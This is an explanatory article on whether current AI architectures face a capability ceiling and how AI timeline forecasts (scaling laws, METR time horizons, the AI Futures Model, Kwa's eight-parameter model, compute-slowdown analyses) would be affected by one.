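# AI Risk Forecasts and the Possible Limits of Current AI Architectures

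## What a capability ceiling would be

A capability ceiling is whatever would stop the current kind of AI system from improving as far as a forecast assumes it will. Many forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, start from a record of growth. For well over a decade, AI systems have improved as their developers spent more on computing power, data and staff, and forecasters extend that record until it reaches some level of ability that matters. Some then estimate how likely a catastrophe is once AI reaches that level. Both steps usually assume that the current kind of system can improve that far. People use the word "ceiling", along with "wall" and "plateau", for several quite different claims about why it might not.

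### The systems and what goes into them

Large language models (LLMs) are at the core of today's leading AI systems. An LLM is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict text, then tune it with further training. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers freeze the parameters when training ends, so the model does not keep learning while in use.

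A network's architecture is its internal structure, as distinct from how people train it. Nearly all leading LLMs use the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017. In a transformer, each token can take in information from every earlier token, and the network calculates how much weight to give each one based on the text it is processing.

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts about six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 10²³ operations.

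Text prediction on this scale is called pretraining, and for some years "scaling" referred almost entirely to it. Developers now scale three more things. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good score, which may come from human approval or from an automatic check such as a program passing its tests. In run-time reasoning, the model writes out long working before it answers, so the extra computation is used on each question. In tool use, software around the model lets it run code, search or operate a computer over many steps. The current approach is the combination of these three methods with pretraining and the network itself. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as a landmark of 2022 and run-time reasoning as one of 2024, so the combination is newer than the network it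 uses.

### The scaling law and its floor

Loss measures how badly a network predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a loss of 2 nats means the right token typically got a probability of about 14%.

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell along a power law. With the model size well chosen for each budget, their fit was

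$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C$ is training computation and $C_0$ a constant. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A model at 3.0 nats would go to 2.67, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 2.38. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the computation, roughly a million times. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude, which is impressive for anything in machine learning, but "law" is a generous word for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local empirical model, because the slope differs between experimental set-ups.

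Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the curve but said one had to come eventually, because language has some unpredictability (entropy) that no predictor can remove. For example, "the capital of France is" leaves little to guess, but a bigger computer does not help predict the name that follows "my sister's name is".

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote that floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models and fitted

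$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for a network of finite size and the third the penalty for finite training. $E$ is the irreducible term, the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, and they put it at 1.69 nats. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the same formula. They got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03; the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. A difference of 0.12 nats sounds like nothing, but there was not much left to gain either. Putting Chinchilla's size and data into the two formulas leaves it about 0.23 nats above the floor on the original constants and 0.16 on the new ones. The two teams' disagreement about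 where the floor lies was more than half as large as the remaining distance to it.

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret $E$ as the entropy of the text, which would be a floor for any predictor, however intelligent, and not a limit specific to LLMs. A limit specific to transformers would be extra loss that no increase in $N$ could remove, and the formula has no separate term for that. The formula makes the second term shrink to zero as $N$ grows, so any permanent shortfall would be included in the fitted value of $E$. The fit therefore can't show whether such a shortfall exists.

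Loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any difficult ability. Kaplan and colleagues point out that appending a string of random tokens to every text would raise the measured loss by a constant without making the model worse at anything. Only the loss above this noise matters, and they note that even a small decrease in it might be a large gain in what the model can do. Reinforcement learning also does not optimize text loss. There is no obvious reason why a model rewarded for working programs would stop improving at the quality of the programs it once learned to predict.

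The loose link between loss and ability is also a problem for optimists. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would keep improving performance on tasks that people care about, and a smooth loss curve does not guarantee that any particular ability will ever appear.

Their 2020 paper includes an estimate of a ceiling of sorts. Their recipe put most of any extra computation into bigger models and increased the data slowly. At a large enough scale, the loss it predicts falls below the lowest loss that so little data could support. The two curves cross at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations) and a loss of 1.7 nats, though the amount of computation could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They conjectured that transformer language models might reach their best performance around this point. DeepMind's Gopher was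 trained with about 6,700 petaflop/s-days. Hoffmann and colleagues then found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. So at least part of the apparent limit came from how the earlier recipe divided computation between model size and data.

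Chinchilla also illustrates effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by a factor for how much better algorithms have become at using it. Finding the factor means estimating how much computation the older recipe would have needed for the same result. If builders had kept to Gopher's 300 billion tokens and only enlarged the model, matching Chinchilla's predicted loss would have taken about eight times Gopher's computation using the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, and over four hundred times using the original ones. Both figures follow from the published fits by simple arithmetic. Forecasts that plot effective compute against time therefore depend on a quantity whose estimate can vary this much with the choice of fit.

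### Four claims that share a name

Sometimes "ceiling" refers only to an input slowdown, in which the supply of chips, electricity, investment, skilled staff or fresh text stops growing as fast as it has. The scaling curve stays the same, but developers move along it more slowly. An input slowdown doesn't show what the current approach could do with more inputs, and progress would pick up again if the missing investment or electricity became available.

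Diminishing returns are a poor reason to announce a ceiling, because the scaling law has had them from the start. Each further 11% reduction in loss takes ten times as much compute as the one before, but further reductions remain possible at any loss above the floor. Diminishing returns combined with a slowdown in inputs do create a practical limit, where the next step is unaffordable. People often mean this when they say scaling is hitting a wall, but the limit is economic and moves whenever algorithms or chips improve.

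A stronger claim is that one necessary kind of ability stays missing while others improve. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has given the clearest statement of it. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he said he expected LLMs to plateau before they become transformative. In June 2026 he added a note saying he basically stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He compared LLMs to chess engines. Stockfish 18 crushes Stockfish 17, which crushes Stockfish 16, but no one expects a chess engine to take over the world. He writes that he should have said LLMs may or may not keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at certain others that are essential to transformative AI. One could still call this a plateau, in the sense that a chess engine would be stuck at 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

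The correction changes what counts as evidence against Byrnes's view. Every new benchmark record seemed to count against the old wording, but the new wording is compatible with such records, and only success at one of the "other things" would count against it. An average over many tests can rise for years while the score on one of them stays near zero, and a job that requires every tested ability, as running a research programme might, can't be done if one is missing. But the new wording makes the claim hard to refute unless its holder names the missing ability in advance. Byrnes's post does not argue for the claim; he says he is withholding his reasons partly because they might help someone build dangerous AI sooner. The 2023 version also grouped people who think LLMs have the wrong design with people who expect data or computation to run out first. The second group is predicting an input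 slowdown.

"Ceiling" can also refer to a proof that a network of some type cannot compute some class of function within some bound. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, compares AI to a tower, which can be built higher with better methods but can't reach the moon, because that takes a rocket. Carlini once thought AI might be limited in this way, but now sees a problem with the argument, because actual physical laws limit towers and it can point to no equivalent for AI. A theorem about transformers could in principle provide one, but it would cover only systems that satisfy its assumptions. For example, a proof about a network answering in one pass may not apply once the network can write out its working or run a program.

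### Architecture, training objective, approach

A claim about a ceiling must also specify which systems the ceiling applies to. One commenter under Byrnes's post objected that "LLMs" was too broad a category and distinguished three claims: that today's exact transformer set-up will never reach general intelligence however large it gets, that no transformer trained on text prediction will, and that no language model containing a transformer will. For forecasting, it helps to sort such claims by what developers would have to replace to get past the ceiling.

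If the transformer has a capability ceiling, AI developers will need a different network to get past it. Much of the rest (chips, data, reinforcement-learning tasks, tools) might carry over, so the delay could be short if a better network exists and someone finds it. There is little evidence on whether one exists. A reader commenting on Byrnes's later essay *Foom & Doom 1* observed that several other architectures match the transformer without substantially beating it. This might mean that network design matters less than people think, in which case any limit probably lies elsewhere. It might also just mean that nobody has found the right design yet.

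A limit on what text prediction can produce may have almost no consequences, because developers already train models in other ways too. An argument that imitating human writing can never yield some ability might be correct and still have little bearing on a model that acquired the ability through reinforcement learning.

A level or kind of ability lies beyond an architectural ceiling only if the current approach as a whole cannot reach it, however much anyone spends. The term "architectural" is loose, because the limit might come from the training. The AI news outlet Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) that some sceptics think the structure of LLMs can never represent the world as people do, while others suspect the training. It quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level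 AI just by scaling LLMs." Taken literally, "just" leaves open the possibility that an LLM with something added could get there, and developers have been adding things. Any claim of a ceiling therefore needs a date, because a sceptic in 2021 could have been right about the LLMs of that year and wrong about products still called LLMs four years later.

### From inputs to risk

Money, chips, power, data and staff determine effective compute, which roughly determines models' loss and test scores. Those scores are an imperfect guide to what the models can do in real work. When that work is AI research, progress feeds back on itself, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The forecast date is when a system crosses the threshold the forecaster has chosen. How much harm follows depends on what happens after that date.

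Each type of ceiling affects a different step in this chain. An input slowdown acts at the start. Diminishing returns mean that a given increase in effective compute raises scores by less. If an ability of the type Byrnes describes were missing, scores would keep rising without a matching improvement in real work, or in some crucial part of it. If research needs that ability, the loop would also stay weak.

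A forecast of dates ends at the threshold. A forecast of risk has to go further. Write $A_T$ for the event that transformative AI arrives by year $T$, and count only catastrophes that AI causes. Then

$$P(\text{catastrophe by } T) = P(A_T)\,P(\text{catastrophe by } T \mid A_T) + P(\text{not } A_T)\,P(\text{catastrophe by } T \mid \text{not } A_T)$$

A ceiling lowers $P(A_T)$ for near years. How far it lowers it for later years depends on how soon a replacement approach turns up. Alexander objects when people skip this step and conclude from "LLMs can never be AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) that AGI is far away, since the missing piece might be small. The probability of catastrophe once transformative AI exists is a separate quantity. It depends on what kind of system arrives, who controls it and how well anyone has prepared, and a ceiling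 on today's models could raise or lower it. Byrnes thinks a plateau-ist can be fairly confident that transformative AI is not imminent, but sees no reason for that person to be much more confident that it will go well. The last product in the formula covers harm from AI that never becomes transformative, and a ceiling gives that term more weight because the world would spend longer with such systems.

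## How forecasts turn scaling into dates

Forecasters differ mainly in which quantity they extrapolate and how high they think it must rise before the AI they have in mind would exist. Once they set that level, their calculations usually no longer account for a possible ceiling, because a line that keeps rising eventually reaches any finite level.

The crudest example is extrapolating revenue. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a small group of forecasters put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion a year, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters admit this is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, but they give it some weight because AI could in principle do any job. The calculation leaves out what LLMs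 can and can't do, so if LLMs prove unable to do most of the economy's work, revenue will fall below the projection and the method won't show this in advance.

### Computing power, with the brain as a yardstick

Some older forecasts extrapolate the growth of computing power. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs and when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around the turn of the century, Kurzweil and Legg predicted it for the late 2020s, and they have not changed that estimate.

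In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain. She also estimated how quickly algorithms would improve, counted that improvement as extra training computation, and used the resulting "effective compute" to estimate when the requirement would be met. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

An anchor is a way of using biology to guess how many operations training will require. Cotra used several and reserved some probability for the case that none of them is enough. That reserved probability is the only part of the method that explicitly allows for a limit on what training can achieve. However fast computing power grows, the forecast can't exceed 100% minus the reserved share. The anchors can represent something a machine might lack only as a need for more operations, so they can't represent an ability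 that no amount of training produces.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI, kept the brain-based requirement and added a research feedback loop. Both divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute is needed to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. The share of tasks automated and the computing power available for experiments and for running AI workers determine how much research gets done. That research makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute and so automates more tasks, though each efficiency gain is harder to find than the last.

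With Davidson's original settings, the model gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than those settings allowed for, and the AI Futures Project finds that newer data bring the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. Both models assume that the current approach suffices, because they treat the extra effective compute needed to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100% as uncertain but always finite. If even 3% of the tasks needed something that more effective compute never supplies, there would be no date for full automation.

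The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good track record. That seems generous so far, because Moravec's first date passed without human-level AI and the dates from Kurzweil and Legg haven't arrived yet.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, extends performance on tasks. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have models attempt the same ones. For each model they fit a curve to the results:

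$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(b\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is how long a task takes a person, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when $t = h$, so $h$ is its 50% time horizon. An 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

On Time Horizon 1.1, the task suite METR (2026) introduced in January, GPT-4 (released in March 2023) has a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet one hour, GPT-5 about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 a little over five hours. A correction in March 2026 lowered the recent values by up to a fifth. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, to the running list in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because the suite has too few tasks that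 long.

The doubling time depends heavily on where the fit starts. It is 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for the data since 2023, and 89 days for the data since 2024. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, which would take 20 months at the fastest of these rates and 45 months at the slowest.

METR's chart plots progress against calendar dates and doesn't include inputs. Extending the line therefore assumes that developers will keep adding money, chips, staff and new training methods as they did in the years the line was fitted to. Slower growth in computing power alone could make each doubling take longer. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suspected, without much confidence, that progress had sped up since 2024 because developers began rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning that year. He thought they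 couldn't keep up that pace once reinforcement learning accounted for most of their training computation, so growth should fall back towards its long-run average.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon are also not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rises. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is evidence against the idea that recent progress is an artefact of the scale, because models passed through the easy range early, and the later doublings came faster despite being harder.

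Kokotajlo lists two further flaws, though he doubts that either matters much in practice. The people who set the human times were not equally skilled, and the more skilled ones tended to do the longer tasks. The curve fit can also give a model a shorter horizon when it has improved on some tasks and got worse on none. This can happen when a strong model gets better at very short tasks, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and can cross 50% at a shorter task length.

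The choice of tasks matters far more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of about four. Horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's suite would therefore have a horizon of about two working months on the first kind of task and less than a day on the second.

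Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the shortfall in real work is much worse than that. He compares forecasts built on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI, and finds that the forecasts greatly overstate the length of research task that AI completes. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Redwood's comparison uses a 50% success rate, which could explain part of the disagreement. But it doesn't obviously explain why Redwood thought the gap wasn't growing quickly while Naam says it widens every month. If Naam is right, horizons on a benchmark can keep doubling with little change to the date at which AI takes over real research.

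METR has changed the test in response to problems like these, and published an update on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

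### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, the most elaborate public forecast, starts from METR's trend. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues released it in December 2025 to succeed the models behind AI 2027, their April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. They run the model thousands of times with different settings to get a range of dates.

Stage 1 ends with the automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The modellers express METR's time horizons as a function of effective compute and guess the time horizon an automated coder would need. They also allow for slower growth in chips, investment, energy and recruitment, which would slow the trend, and for AI's contribution to research, which would speed it up.

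They also expect horizon doublings to get easier. They argue that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would give it an infinite horizon, so the curve has to shoot up at some point. This argument holds if that AI comes out of the trend they are extending. Someone who expects an architectural ceiling rejects that assumption, and could accept that the curve will shoot up one day but expect progress with the current approach to level off first.

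The forecast dates depend heavily on this assumption. Suppose that 15 doublings remain, the first takes four months, and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. All 15 would take two years and eight months. They would take five years if every doubling took four months, and more than ten and a half years if each took 10% longer than the last. The AI Futures Model applies the same kind of factor to effective compute. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reports that changing this "doubling difficulty growth factor" alone can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In Kokotajlo's version, switching from accelerating doublings to constant ones delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

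The required horizon is just as hard to settle. Kokotajlo wonders whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. Starting from five hours, reaching one month takes about five doublings, and reaching 100 years takes about fifteen.

Stage 2 runs from the automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher, which makes all human researchers at the company obsolete. Getting there requires what the modellers call research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. How long the stage lasts depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes automatic, how fast it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows progress.

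In Stage 3, AI improves itself without human researchers. Each doubling of its research speed comes faster than the last if improvements in its research taste outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With Lifland's median settings and taste as the only thing improving, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The doublings speed up in 38% of simulations. Growing computing power also helps, so takeoff can be quick even when better taste alone wouldn't make the doublings speed up, but in some runs the rapid progress stalls until more chips arrive.

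None of these stages allows for an ability that stays missing permanently. The modellers represent the automation of coding as an S-shaped curve that levels off above 100%, by default at 105%, so it crosses 100% at some finite level of effective compute. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update explains that a curve levelling off at exactly 100% would always leave some important coding tasks that people do better, which the modellers find unrealistic. They may well be right about AI in general, but whether the current approach would always leave such tasks is disputed, and they assume it would not when they set the curve's limit above 100%.

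### What Lifland added by hand

With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and limitations in the model. The earlier model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, while he had chosen 2030 on instinct, and he now thought his instinct had been closer. He was also concerned that the model in effect treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. He guessed that modelling data properly would lengthen the timeline somewhat, at least where developers can't rely fully on synthetic data.

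Lifland's final distribution in December 2025 had its 10th percentile at 2027.5, its median at 2032.5 and its 90th percentile at 2085. This puts 40% of the probability in the five years before the median and another 40% in the 52.5 years after it. Lifland added 23 years to the model's 90th percentile, which was 2062.

That upper tail has to cover everything that could delay an automated coder for decades, including scarce chips or data, doublings that get harder, an unnoticed error in the model, and a lasting architectural ceiling. The tail therefore gives only an upper bound on the probability of a ceiling. Anyone who adopts Lifland's distribution is giving at most a 10% chance to a ceiling that nobody gets past before 2085. A ceiling that a replacement approach overcame in 2045 would fall between the median and the 90th percentile, a range that holds 40% of the probability.

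Kokotajlo put less probability on late dates, with a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He thought the most plausible limits of the current approach were continual learning and data efficiency (how much a system learns from a given amount of data). But he also thought it quite plausible that much larger versions of current systems could automate nearly all AI research without either, and he expected new approaches to follow soon after. If he is right, a limit below full human ability would delay AGI very little, provided it lies above the level needed for AI research.

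### Kwa's eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa wanted something easier to understand and less dependent on time horizons, and in February 2026 he set out a model with eight, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It consists of two equations:

$$S'(t) = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f(t) = \sigma\big(v\,(\log (C S) - \log E)\big)$$

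$S$ is how efficient algorithms have become, $C$ is computing power and $L$ is human research labour. The product $CS$ is effective compute. $f$ is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and $E$ is the effective compute at which $f$ is one half.

The first equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI does half of the tasks, twice as much human labour goes into each of the rest. The $1/(1-f)$ term accounts for this. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ determine how much research output rises with labour and with computing power, and $\beta$ determines how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The second equation converts effective compute into automation, and $v$ determines how readily that happens. Together the equations form a feedback loop, because more automation speeds up research, which raises $S$ and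 therefore $f$.

Kwa calls his inputs "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. He assumes that in January 2026 algorithms were improving fivefold a year and AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks. Moving from 50% to 73% automation takes $e^{1/v}$ times as much effective compute. He puts $1/v$ between 1.5 and 4.2, which makes the multiple about 4.5 to 67. He also puts $\beta$ between 0.3 and 1, $\alpha+\zeta$ between 0.8 and 1, and labour's share of that sum between 0.12 and 0.35. He assumes that research staff double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then about twofold, slowing gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058.

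A rough hand calculation gives a date close to Kwa's. With mid-range values, $f$ starts at 0.375 and $1/v$ is 2.85, so reaching 99% automation takes about two million times as much effective compute. At the initial rates, computing power and algorithms together increase effective compute 13-fold a year, so the increase takes 5.7 years and gives a date in autumn 2031. In Kwa's simulations neither rate stays constant, and the median is about a year later. He gives it as late 2032 in his introduction and mid-2032 further down, and says he doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

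Kwa meant the model to be conservative. It doesn't use time horizons or build in faster-than-exponential growth, and the automated fraction $f$ approaches 100% without reaching it. Even so, in most runs research output by 2035 is at least 300 times today's. Most of that increase comes from computing power, which he assumes grows roughly a thousandfold by then. With mid-range exponents, that growth multiplies research output by more than 100, while raising automation to 99.9% multiplies it by about four.

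Only $\beta$ and $1/v$ can delay the 99% date much. Raising $\beta$ to 0.9 moves it to 2034. The date falls after 2036 only if $\beta$ is high and $1/v$ is above about 3.6. Kwa therefore thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

He uses "wall" to mean something like three conditions occurring together: growth in computing power and labour slows around 2030, there are no architectural breakthroughs, and AI companies find nothing new on which they can usefully spend. His inputs already include a marked slowdown in computing power and labour growth after 2029, so a wall would require an even sharper one. He considers the last condition unlikely because developers have already found several things to scale besides pretraining, and one or two more could keep progress going.

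This definition of a wall mostly covers limits on inputs and running out of ideas. It doesn't cover the sort of limit that Byrnes describes, where scaling continues to bring gains but one necessary ability never appears. Suppose 5% of AI research tasks need that ability, so that $f$ in Kwa's equations levels off at 95%. Automation then never reaches 99%, under any setting of the eight parameters, but research output falls surprisingly little. Compared with no automation, the labour term multiplies output by about 2.6 at 99% automation and about 1.9 at 95%. AI companies would still have enormous research capacity, which they could use to look for the missing ability.

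### The forecasts during 2026

The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts every few months. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the December figures, moving Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

The AI Futures Project's August update changed the dates only slightly but rebuilt the first stage. Its forecasters now considered time horizons a weak basis for the date, because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added revenue as a second basis and coding uplift, their favourite, as a third. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies.

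In the simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2, the doubling time of (uplift − 1) at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. The starting value is uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up in April, whereas a METR experiment had measured 1.04 to 1.2, a result METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 adds almost a year.

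All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is modest support at best, because the same people chose the settings for each method, and they say a subconscious wish to confirm earlier views may have influenced them. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%.

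From August on, the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. They therefore aren't directly comparable with forecasts of what will actually happen.

The dates moved sharply in November because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research.

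Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

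They used several methods, and got these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| What they extended | Date |
|---|---|
| AI research taste, in a straight line at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
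| Davidson's simple model of a software-only feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last row shows how little these methods could reveal about a ceiling. Filtering selects among simulated futures, and in the AI Futures Model coding always becomes fully automatable at some level of effective compute. No new evidence could make the filter select a future in which progress doubles in speed for a year and then stalls because AI lacks one ability, since the model never generates such a future.

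The public evidence is also thin. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks some people are overreacting to a report whose contents they should largely have expected.

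The row on research taste is the most relevant to the question of a ceiling. In the filtered runs, AI in September 2026 typically has the taste of a median human researcher, and the forecasters extrapolate from there towards the level of the best. Some direct evidence supports them. The August update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But ten days after the November forecast, METR reported that models had not designed one evaluation its staff could use, and designing evaluations is a research task with no answer key. Both results could easily be right, in which case "taste" covers at least two abilities and the forecasters have been extrapolating the one that is easier to measure.

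## What happens to the dates if compute growth slows

Forecast dates can slip by years even if today's architecture has no ceiling, because the trends behind them come from a period of fast growth in computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) concluded in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that if this growth slowed, growth in METR's time horizons would slow in the same proportion. Halving the growth rate of computing power, for example, would halve the growth rate of the horizons.

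### From computing power to time horizons

Their argument starts with the idea that a model's time horizon $Y$ depends only on effective compute, the product of training computation $C$ and an algorithmic multiplier $A$:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

They then assume that better algorithms come from experiments. Progress depends on the computing power available for experiments, $E$, and on how much researchers have already found:

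$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much extra experiments help and $\beta$ sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If $A^{\beta}$ grows faster than $E^{\lambda}$, this ratio shrinks and algorithmic progress slows down. If it grows more slowly, progress speeds up. The growth rate of algorithms, $g_A$, therefore settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute:

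$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

With inputs growing as fast as they have been, half of any gap closes within months.

Let $\gamma$ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon then grows at $\gamma(g_C + g_A)$. If a company splits its computing power between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both grow at the same rate $g$, and

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

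Halving $g$ halves $g_Y$ as long as $\gamma$ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that $\gamma$ was constant from 2019 to 2025 because horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates over that period. They estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45 and take $\lambda/\beta \approx 0.95$ from earlier work on OpenAI. The multiplier is then about 0.89, so the horizon grows almost as fast as computing power. OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025 roughly matches this.

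A steady rise in two quantities is weak evidence that one drives the other, since anything else that grew exponentially over those years would fit too. Whitfill and colleagues therefore also checked $\gamma$ within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members share their algorithms and differ mainly in training computation. If the theory holds, a plot of the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of computation should be a straight line with the same slope for each family. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other horizons from benchmark scores.

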